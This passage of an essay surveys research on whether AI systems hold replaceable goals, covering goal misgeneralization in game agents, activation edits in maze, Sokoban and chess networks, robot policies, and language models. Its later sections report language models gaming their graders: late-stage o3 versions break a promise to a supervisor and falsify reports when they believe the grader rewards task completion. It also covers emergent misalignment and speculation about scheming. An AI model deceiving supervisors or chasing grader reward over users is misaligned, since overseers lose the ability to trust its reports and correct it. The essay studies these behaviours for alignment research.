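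Goal reductionism, as Belrose and Pope describe it, also combines two separate claims. The first is that having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern. The second is that networks produce this pattern through many heuristics and no stored goal. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, they could say that a route planner's goal is just its tendency to direct people to the airport, and still agree that it has a destination field that anyone can edit. Only the second claim bears on goal slots, and we can't establish it by deciding what the word "goal" means.

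Goal realism can also be true of a system that has no goal slot. A man may turn down a job abroad because he wants to be with his family. His wish explains the decision even if it is so mixed up with his habits and feelings that nobody could replace it and leave the rest of him unchanged.

When Carlsmith buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, he has in mind both the goal and how the ticket will help him achieve it. He worries that goal reductionism misses this kind of explanation. The trip is more like an assignment than a final goal, so the example doesn't show that his deeper reasons for going have a similar structure. But he agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a very thin sense.

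### Behaviourism for language models

Belrose and Pope think goal reductionism makes an AI's goals easier to predict. They say training shapes almost all AIs to imitate some set of data, and they also interpret reinforcement learning as a form of imitation. If the data contain behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal, we can describe a model that imitates it well as pursuing that goal too. They acknowledge that data often contain conflicting patterns and that it is unclear which will have more influence in unfamiliar situations. But they think researchers can study such questions, whereas goal realism leads only to untestable speculation.

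Wentworth objected that this was essentially behaviourism, an approach to psychology that explains what people do by their past stimuli and rewards rather than by inner states. He thought psychologists had abandoned it for good reasons that probably apply to language models too.

Belrose thought psychologists' reasons for rejecting behaviourism had been pretty bad. Psychologists have failed to reproduce many of their field's published findings, so Belrose has little confidence in the field's ability to recognise bad ideas. Belrose also argued that behaviourism is much more plausible for AI than for people, because training algorithms such as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. Wentworth admired Belrose's boldness in defending behaviourism, but the two didn't pursue the subject.

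We can infer less from the equations than Belrose suggests. The updates they describe raise the probability of rewarded actions in the situations that occur during training, by changing weights that also affect what the model does in other situations. To predict whether a model rewarded for collecting gold coins will also go for gold cupcakes, we need to know something about how its weights produce its actions, even if we never use the word "goal".

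The dispute is therefore about whether trained networks contain parts that encode goals and control behaviour, including in new situations. Wentworth guessed that Belrose and Pope's overall point about goals was mostly true of language models and false of humans. He didn't base this guess on their arguments, most of which he found too confused to be much evidence about either. Since he wrote in 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks, so his guess may fit current models less well.

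### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that reading goals from behaviour is harder for language models than for animals. We usually explain an action by attributing a desire and a belief. If a dog creeps towards a table, it probably wants food and believes that someone has left some there unattended. We can infer the belief because we already have a good idea of what dogs want. With a language model, we often know neither what it wants nor what it believes. If it gives a user a wrong answer, it might want to mislead the user, or it might believe the answer is right.

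A model that only produces text presents a further problem. If it contradicts itself, there are no other actions we can look at to decide which statement it believes. The paper suggests that researchers may learn more from agents that act in richer environments.

Goal reductionism is harder to apply than Belrose and Pope suggest, because the same behaviour can fit different descriptions of a model's goal, depending on what we think the model believes. Arghal and colleagues could interpret many of their model's wrong turns only because they had also reconstructed its map of the grid. They concluded that researchers need to examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They also found that, as the model reasoned, these representations came to hold less information about locations and more about its next move.

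*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts Dennett's intentional stance with Fodor's *intentional realism*, the view that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause actions. The paper warns against treating goal-like text as evidence that a language model has goals, because such models learn to imitate people. It also cites a 1990 account by Cohen and Levesque, in which an agent should keep a goal until it has achieved it or realised that it can't, and then drop it. This suggests that a goal realist could look inside a model for a representation that persists and is dropped in the same way, at least for tasks that can end. An agent whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible for the rest of time might never reach the point where it should drop that goal.

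The paper also reports that inserting an encoding from one run of a model into a separate run with a different user request could reveal the model's future actions in many situations. The first run must therefore have contained information about what the model was going to do, but that information need not have caused the actions. To show that the encoding guided the model's actions, researchers would have to change it during the original task and find that the model then acted differently.

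## What has been found inside game-playing and robot networks

Small networks that play games are the easiest to edit and observe for changes, because the things they could be pursuing are few and visible on the screen. Much of this work grew out of a 2021 result that involved no editing.

### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels,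 compared with 55.50% for a baseline that picked up coins only in passing. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

This looks very much as if SGD had filled a goal slot with "the right-hand end" instead of "the coin", because the agent kept its skill and only its destination was wrong. Small changes to the training levels also seemed to correct the goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the levels, the agents missed it much less often. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

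But an agent without a goal slot could behave in exactly the same way. It might have learned to run right, jump over gaps and avoid monsters. Running right would then be part of its skill at getting through a level, with no separate destination to replace. The agent's improvement when the coin's position varied during training is consistent with both explanations, because SGD can adjust any of the weights. SGD may have changed a stored goal or built new skills, such as spotting a coin and turning back for it.

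Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization can't separate these possibilities either, because it depends only on the agent's path. It compares how likely that path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, an agent that kept going to the goal's old position counted as goal-directed with a probability of 99.99%. The probability was about 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The measure distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost skill, but the researchers say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

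In another of their games, the line between goal and subgoal was unclear. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. This behavior could be described as wanting keys or as a habit of picking them up.

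Another test of the CoinRun agent gives some evidence against a single stored goal. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's target, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through and kept running right all 114 times. If the system held one goal, its two components weren't both using it. The actor could still have had a goal of its own, however, because the critic plays no part in choosing actions after training.

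### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the maze's top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

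"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports tests on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which seemed to matter even when the number of steps was the same. A mouse that planned the best route to a stored goal would have no reason to use this distance, since it ignores walls. The cheese seems to have attracted the mouse by being close by in the image.

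The network processes the picture in *channels*, grids of numbers laid out like the maze. About halfway through, there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 in which the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. To check that the mouse used these channels, they replaced the numbers in them with ones recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly through the location of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

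The researchers then manually set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value. This often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze and past the real cheese.

This worked better for some places than others. For each square, the researchers calculated the average probability (a geometric mean) that the mouse would take each correct step on the direct route there. Across all squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These probabilities are per step, so the chance of following a whole route is much lower. With a probability of 0.7 at every step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The edits were also less reliable the further the target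 was from the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Judged by the five conditions for a goal slot, the edit changed an identifiable part of the network and left the weights alone. But that part could hold only locations, the edit did not reliably redirect the mouse, and the mouse was much better at reaching some locations than others.

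The edit also probably did not change a goal. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, which is more like a belief. If a friend persuades you that the cheese is in the cellar and you go down to look, you still want cheese. Changing the mouse's goal would make it seek something else.

In another experiment that came closer to this, researchers recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activations as the mouse moved. The mouse then ignored the cheese, usually moving as if the cheese were hidden, so the edit may also have affected what the mouse could see. Adding the difference didn't make the mouse any keener on cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the top-right corner drew the mouse further into that corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the mouse's tendency to go there. If the network had a single goal slot, installing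 a new goal should have removed the old one. This network seems to contain several attractions, some of which the researchers could strengthen or weaken separately.

### Editing plans in Sokoban

The mouse may not have been planning at all, but Sokoban requires more foresight. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse, and since boxes can't be pulled, one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network that becomes very good at this game through reward alone, without a built-in world model or search program. It runs the same three layers three times before every move, so it can repeat a computation in a way that a transformer can't within a single pass.

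Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the agent's plan for each square of the board. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which direction, and another predicted whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction. Together the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

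The researchers then edited the agent's plans in levels they had designed with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction the agent or box needed to go at the start of the long one. The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar strength worked at most 34% of the time. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent also solved the level, so these edits changed the agent's route but not its goal.

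In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a network builds its plans. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold planned movements. For instance, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced the number solved by 10.5%. When they wrote new directions into the channels for box and agent movements, they could make the agent take a different action they had chosen 88.1% of the time.

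The planning works roughly as follows:

1. One set of weights responds to the boxes and targets in the picture and marks the squares next to them.
2. A second set extends each mark a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

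The agent usually takes the shortest route, even though its plan channels don't record the length of a route. All routes grow at about the same speed, so the shortest one normally connects first and suppresses the others. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward with every step, so an observer who didn't know about this mechanism might conclude that one of its goals is to finish quickly.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the agent with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to fill in. The agent took the longer route. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it took the short one. The agent's preference for short routes comes from how its planning machinery runs, not from a stored preference that could be rewritten. Removing it would mean changing the engine, which violates the fifth condition.

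The goal of getting boxes onto targets might be easier to separate. Several channels mark where the targets are, and writing a false target into them might lead the agent to push a box there. Like the edits to the cheese channels, this would change only where the agent took the targets to be. Making it push boxes into corners instead would require changing the weights that start routes at targets. The machinery for extending routes and avoiding walls might still work, since it is much the same for any destination. The edits in these two studies changed the agent's routes and didn't test this.

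One experiment improved the agent's planning without changing its goal. The agent had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, and on much larger boards its plans faded before they connected. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that maintain and extend plans, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level. It was still putting boxes on targets, so its planning ability and its goal are separable to some extent.

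Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimizer because it plans internally and the numbers in its plan channels also act as estimates of how good each move is. If they are right, the network is a real example of a mesa-objective without a clean goal slot, since the same numbers represent both what the agent will do and how much it values doing it. They found similar structures in four more networks they trained separately, but all five have the same design and play the same game.

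An earlier study from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), suggested that understanding how networks represent their objectives could help detect and correct goal misgeneralization. The later work makes detection look more promising than correction, because researchers can now read this agent's plans in detail, but part of what it pursues isn't stored anywhere they could correct without changing how it plans.

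### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. The network is a transformer that chooses a move in a single pass, and even without the search it plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network by itself to find out whether it had learned to look ahead or relied on recognising good-looking positions.

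The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They slightly altered the position in each puzzle, recorded the network's activations on the altered version, and copied the activations for one square into the network as it worked on the original. The most revealing square was the destination of the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Copying the activations there cut the log odds of the best first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares of the immediate move and of the alteration, the most important other square in each puzzle gave an average cut of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

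The network also has a component that carries information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. The network contains about 1.5 million numbers of the kind found in this component. When the researchers set just one of those in the component to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was large enough to reduce a 50% chance of the best move to 18%. A probe could predict the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

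A transformer can learn to look a few moves ahead in a single forward pass, despite doubts that such networks can search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the chess network Leela processes information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does this varies greatly with the position.

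These edits disrupt a good plan without giving the network a different one, and none of them changes its aim of winning. To test whether that aim is replaceable, researchers would have to redirect the same look-ahead toward another goal, such as finishing with as many pawns as possible.

Later work suggests this would be difficult. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on a set of "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The paper concludes that it was overridden by *learned priors*, roughly the network's expectations about which moves are good. Like Stockfish's specialised methods, these priors developed for winning, and would still favour winning moves if someone aimed the look-ahead at keeping pawns. The network's goal would then be partly in the look-ahead and partly in the priors that compete with it.

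### When the goal is an input

The designers of these game-playing agents didn't give them a place to put a goal. Other agents receive a goal as an input, which seems to guarantee the first condition. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied one such agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. It learns to reach a single goal, such as a position in a four-room maze, without any reward.

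Like the forward-backward agents described earlier, this one learns a list of numbers for each state (here called ψ) and another for each combination of state and action. It favours actions whose lists best match the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues proved, under an assumption about how the lists line up after training, that this amounts to maximising the expected value of

Σ γ<sup>t</sup> ψ(s<sub>t</sub>)·ψ(g),

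where s<sub>t</sub> is the agent's state after t steps, g is the goal and γ is the discount. In effect, the agent gets a reward at every step for being in a state whose list resembles the goal's list.

At first almost every state resembles the goal. As the agent explores without success, the states it has visited come to resemble the goal less, which pushes it towards new places. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal more, so the agent keeps taking that route.

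The researchers tested this in several ways. When, partway through training, they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal, the agent went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. When they gave a patch of floor in one room the same list as the goal, the agent visited that room much more and often detoured to the patch on its way to the real goal. When they gave every state in a room the negative of the goal's list, the agent avoided the room and took another route.

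In the last two experiments, the researchers changed what the agent pursued by changing only its representations of other places. Its assigned goal stayed the same. The goal input works as a pointer to something the agent already represents, so its effect depends on the agent's representations. Someone can replace the goal without changing the engine, but changing the engine can also redirect the agent while the goal in the slot stays the same. This could matter for an AI that keeps learning after its developers set its goal.

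### Robots that ignore their instructions

Many robot policies take their goal as a sentence, such as "pick up the blue block". In November 2026, Li, Li and colleagues reported simulated tests of twelve of these policies in *MANIPSCOPE*. They placed several objects in front of the robot and reran the same starting arrangement, naming a different object each time. A policy passed only if it moved the named object first under every instruction. The pooled results leave out two policies, one that reads task names instead of instructions and one that could hardly do its training tasks.

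| System | Moved the right object under every instruction | Moved the same object under every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten robot policies together | 3.9% | 68% |
| LingBot-VA, the best of the ten | 17% | 50% |
| Random choice of object | 16% | 33% |
| Agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 | 88% | 2% |

The ten policies did worse than random choice because they kept going for the same object. Nine of them could reliably do at least nine of the ten related training tasks, so they had the physical skills. But each block task in training had a single fixed goal, so the policies had never needed the instruction to know which block to move. On three training tasks the researchers examined, the policies usually went for the block the demonstrations handled first.

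These results fit the earlier argument that training favours a replaceable goal only when the goal keeps changing. The designers gave these policies a place for a goal, but most of the policies didn't learn to use it to choose between objects. Their movement skills were more flexible. In three scenes with 10 starting arrangements each, a policy called DM0.5 working alone failed at least one instruction from every arrangement. When a separate AI agent chose the object and DM0.5 carried out the movement, the pair followed every instruction from 7 arrangements in one scene, 6 in another and 3 in the third.

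Li and colleagues also tried to transfer a goal from one run to another inside Motus, a policy that predicts both its actions and a video of what will happen next. They replaced its internal representations of the future with those from a run that had a different instruction. The predicted actions changed, but they hardly moved towards the object named in the other run. The average shift in its favour was 0.56 millimetres (95% interval −0.019 to 1.299), so the true effect could be zero. The researchers calculated where the new actions would have taken the robot's arm but didn't carry them out, so we don't know which object it would have grasped.

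This is only weak evidence that Motus has no replaceable goal. In a separate test with two instructions for the same layout, it followed both in just 1 of 40 pairs, so the other run may often have had the same target despite its different instruction. The predicted videos support this, since they showed different targets in only two of the comparisons the researchers could read. A better test would start with a policy that reliably follows its instructions, transfer the representations from one run to another, and let the robot act on the result. To meet the third condition, the robot would have to go for the new object from many starting positions, because almost any disturbance inside a network can change what it does.

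## What has been found inside language models

Unlike most of those robot policies, a large language model will usually do whatever task someone types. Suppose a user asks for a poem about a garden. That task comes from the prompt and lasts as long as the conversation. While writing, the model may plan to end a line with "green", a plan that lasts for a few words. If the model also tends to flatter people, that tendency comes from its training and will appear again when the next user asks about tax.

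The goal count covers only dispositions that persist from one prompt to the next, and many of these, like the flattery, may not be goals. Lasting dispositions are also harder to edit than tasks or plans. Anyone can replace a task by typing a new one, and researchers can sometimes replace a plan by editing a model's activations. To change a lasting disposition, they usually train the model further, which may also alter other things.

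### Habits that override the task

A prompt has a place for the model's task, but the model may not use the task written there. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models that act as agents, mainly in a text-based game of household chores. The agent reads a goal, the history so far and a list of available actions, then chooses an action.

Developers usually train such agents on examples that pair each situation with a single goal. If the goal in every example from a shopping site's checkout page is to buy something, the agent can learn to place the order there without reading the goal, much as the robot policies learned to ignore their instructions. It may then place the order even when a user wants to go back and change the basket.

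Guo and colleagues describe what this habit leaves out with a formula for the worth of an action a in a situation s, given a goal g. Slightly simplified, it is

J<sub>g</sub>(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) u<sub>g</sub>(s′),

where T is the probability that the action leads to the result s′, u<sub>g</sub> is how useful that result is for the goal, and the sum covers all possible results. As in the planner with a separate world model, only u changes with the goal, but training with one goal per situation never requires an agent to reason this way.

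The EVOKE method keeps the situation and history the same and changes the goal. The researchers try out the possible actions, label the ones that help with each goal, and train the agent to rank those above the others. They focus especially on wrong actions that the agent favours. For example, when an agent is holding a dirty cup and has to put a clean one on the table, it tends to put the dirty cup down, so training teaches it to rank going to the sink higher.

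All the agents in this comparison began by imitating successful runs. The last three then received the same amount of further training.

| Further training | Goals in each situation | Success in new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | One | 60.4% |
| Ranking actions | One | 85.9% |
| Imitating good actions | Several | 84.3% |
| Ranking actions (EVOKE) | Several | 91.8% |

Most of the improvement came from further training of any kind. Varying the goals improved the ranking method by about six percentage points, and training on varied goals without ranking did no better than ranking with one goal.

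A second test measured the habits directly. It used 812 pairs of goals, and the two goals in each pair shared a situation but required different actions. The agent that had only imitated successful runs chose correctly for both goals in 19.5% of pairs, compared with 0.3% expected from random choice. More than half of its errors were actions that would have been right for the other goal. After EVOKE, errors of this kind made up 6.4% of decisions.

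The agent chose poorly even though its activations contained information about what its actions would do. Guo and colleagues used probes to predict the result of an action from these activations before the agent took it, such as whether an object would end up clean. They checked cases where the same words led to different results, so the wording alone couldn't reveal the answer. The probes were right more than 97% of the time, even on the original language model before it had any training on the game, compared with 65% to 68% on a network of the same design with random weights.

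Here the agent had the knowledge before it could use it for arbitrary goals, which fits the idea of an engine partly separate from any goal. But the probes tested for knowledge of the consequences of actions, not for a stored goal. Arghal and colleagues did look for a stored goal in their grid experiment. They could read the assigned goal's approximate position, but editing that information in a single layer had no effect. Both studies also concern goals assigned to the agent. EVOKE improves an agent's use of whatever goal the user supplies, but doesn't explain why the agent works for the user.

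### Replacing a planned rhyme

The best-known experiment on plans is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", the word that line would end with. When the researchers suppressed this representation and inserted one for "green", the model wrote a different second line that made sense and ended in "green".

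The edit changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. For one line, something in the model worked rather like a goal slot. When the researchers replaced the target it held, the model still used its grammar and sense of the poem to reach the new one. But the model was still completing a couplet because someone had asked it to. The edit changed how it completed the couplet, much as the edits to the Sokoban agent made it take a longer route.

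Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used simpler tools to look for the same thing in many other models. They could change which rhyme a model produced by adding a pattern to its activations that pushed it towards a family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight". The same method could change the answer a model was about to give to a question. Computing cost $600 to $800, according to the project's report on the funding site Manifund.

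Ma and Rui report less encouraging results in *Where's the Plan?*. They tested three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and better in larger models. They then copied activations between runs to see whether the models depended on this information, and found that only the Gemma-3 model with 27 billion weights did.

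The two studies may be compatible. Adding a strong pattern for "-ight" shows that a model can write towards a rhyme it is given in advance. Copying activations between runs tests whether the model normally relies on the information at that point. Most of these models apparently work out the rhyme in another way or at another place.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Persistent dispositions are closer to what Carlsmith's goal slot would hold, and some striking evidence about them comes from an unintended effect of training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society that were unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later work produced the same effect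 in models from several developers by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

A small amount of training on one subject changed how the model behaved on many others. This broad effect resembles replacing the goal "help people" in a goal slot with something worse, but the details fit that description less well.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, then tested two ways of repairing it by adding a pattern for honesty to its activations. They had extracted this pattern from the original, well-behaved model.

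| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After training on risky financial data | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| The same, with honesty added (first method) | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| The same, with honesty added (second method) | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The training had a large effect, but more than half of the model's answers still did not count as misaligned. The model was probably not hiding a bad goal in those answers, because a competent schemer would be unlikely to give openly bad answers to four questions in ten.

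The bottom two rows are even harder to reconcile with a single new goal. Adding honesty made the model considerably more honest than the original, but it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. If one replaced goal had caused both the dishonesty and the other bad answers, making the model more honest than the original should also have removed most of those other answers. The training seems to have shifted several partly independent traits.

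Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict how aligned the later model's answer to a question would be from the activations that the question produced in the original model, before the narrow training. A model's response to training on bad financial advice therefore depends on what it had already learned about each subject, as well as on the new training.

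They also changed the training schedule to try to teach the model the narrow task without the broad misalignment, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Other researchers have investigated adding an explicit penalty for changes to the model's behaviour outside the task. If such a penalty is needed, the broad change is presumably easier for SGD to make than the narrow one.

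### One direction inside the network

The changes inside the network can be remarkably small. Instead of adjusting all of a model's weights, researchers can leave them fixed and train a small addition called an adapter. The simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, contains two lists of numbers, a and b. If a layer receives the activations x, the adapter changes the layer's output by

b × (a·x).

In a rank-1 adapter, the dot product a·x measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input x, and the adapter adds the pattern b in proportion. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, training the adapter means adjusting 2,000 numbers instead of a million weights. Yet a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, according to the review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*.

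Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow training, and their results are compatible with this. The changes on the training examples overlapped to a moderate or high degree with the changes on unrelated test questions. Much the same internal shift seems to be involved when the model gives bad financial advice and when it answers badly about something else.

An adapter of this kind meets part of the definition of a goal slot, because it is an identifiable part of the model and everything outside it stays the same. But researchers train each adapter to produce one change, and there is no sign that they could write "paperclips" or "staples" into it like an address into a route planner. The thermostat's setting is a closer comparison. Summarising work on *persona vectors*, which are similar patterns for traits such as maliciousness, Qureshi likens them to a dial. Turning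 it gives researchers some control over malicious behaviour but doesn't reveal the model's whole idea of evil.

These measurements also do not show whether a changed model is as capable as before. Alignment and honesty scores assess the character of an answer, so a model could lose some of its skill at planning or programming without its scores changing. To test the fourth condition, researchers would have to give the changed model hard tasks that serve its supposed new goal and see whether it did them as well as the original model did tasks that served its own goal.

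### A new character or a loose set of traits

One explanation for the breadth of emergent misalignment is that the training changes which character the model plays. In 2026 Anthropic researchers described a *persona selection model*, in which a language model learns from human writing to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A person who knowingly hands over insecure code is probably careless or malicious in other ways too. On this account, training a model to write such code would make that sort of character more likely to appear, along with its views about power and society.

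*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses this picture to suggest that a model's motivations might be high-level features it uses to simulate a persona. These features sit between the input and the features that select each word. Training could strengthen such a feature along with the outputs it leads to. The proposal is a form of goal realism because it treats motivations as real parts of the mechanism, but it doesn't require the model to store one goal in a single place.

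A character includes much more than the goal that would fill a goal slot. Carlsmith's animal rights advocate, for example, notices different things from the other applicant and hesitates at different moments. If training replaces one character with another, it also changes habits and skills that the goal-slot picture assigns to the engine. But both characters use the same network's knowledge of language, medicine and programming. So what the network knows could be fairly cleanly separated from the character that uses it, even if the character's goals and habits are thoroughly mixed.

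Betley now favours a vocabulary that assumes even less. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of patterns, meaning computations that are activated in particular contexts and influence the model's actions. An example is a pattern that makes a robot grab trash whenever trash appears near the middle of its view. Betley argues that terms matching what training strengthens and weakens should help researchers predict and control models, whether or not the patterns together form a goal.

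Both the uneven answers after narrow training and the separation between honesty and other kinds of good behaviour fit this description. But patterns that shift together across subjects as different as finance and politics must be at least partly connected. Desirable traits appear to spread in the same way. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits improved a model on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to undo it. All these results are probably best described as a partial change of character, and none of them required the model to acquire a specific new aim, let alone a long-term one.

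Prompts complicate this further, because a prompt can also ask for a character. In *Character training side effects*, researchers trained models on three written characters, gave each model three prompts, and calculated how much of the variation in behaviour came from the training and how much from the prompt. Prompting could achieve much the same effect as training, with somewhat stronger side effects. A model trained on a loving character also kept to it under different prompts better than a model trained on a misaligned character did. Some dispositions therefore seem to persist more firmly than others, whereas if the goal-slot picture were right, all of them should persist equally well.

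### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward seeking is the persistent disposition that bears most directly on scheming. A model's ordinary behaviour can't reveal it as long as users want the same thing as the grader, which is whatever scores the model's outputs (often an automated program). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) avoided this problem by changing what models believed.

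Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, one set of documents might say that graders reward single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders insist on double ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model on this set and a second copy on a set with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and checked which quotation marks they used. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

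The researchers needed two opposed authorities because a model told what one authority favors may infer that another favors it too. In an early experiment, they told a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders that EU law required a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leaders must support EU law, so it adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learns only that graders like something may infer that users like it, and adopt it for the users' sake.

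Across 14 kinds of programming task, later versions of o3 sided with the grader against users, leaders and the law more than the earliest version did. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Reinforcement learning apparently made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

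In a more worrying test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
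| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The changed belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. (Odds of 87 to 13 are roughly 6.7, odds of 9 to 91 are roughly 0.1, and the first is 68 times the second before rounding.) The late version already broke the promise at about the higher rate before it read any of the documents. The documents therefore did not create its dishonesty, but they could largely remove it by persuading the model that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave similar results.

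### Why this suggests a pointer

If the late version's goal had been to complete tasks or to be honest, news about the grader's tastes should have made little difference. It behaved more like someone who always orders the chef's recommendation, and so eats fish one day and lamb the next. The model's goal could be a pointer, something like "whatever the grader rewards", and its beliefs about the grader would then determine what it tries to do.

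The experiment redirected the model's behaviour by changing those beliefs without changing its aim. Editing the cheese channels in the maze network likewise redirected behaviour by changing what the network took to be true. Replacing the goal would require making the model care about what users want instead of what graders want, without changing its beliefs about either.

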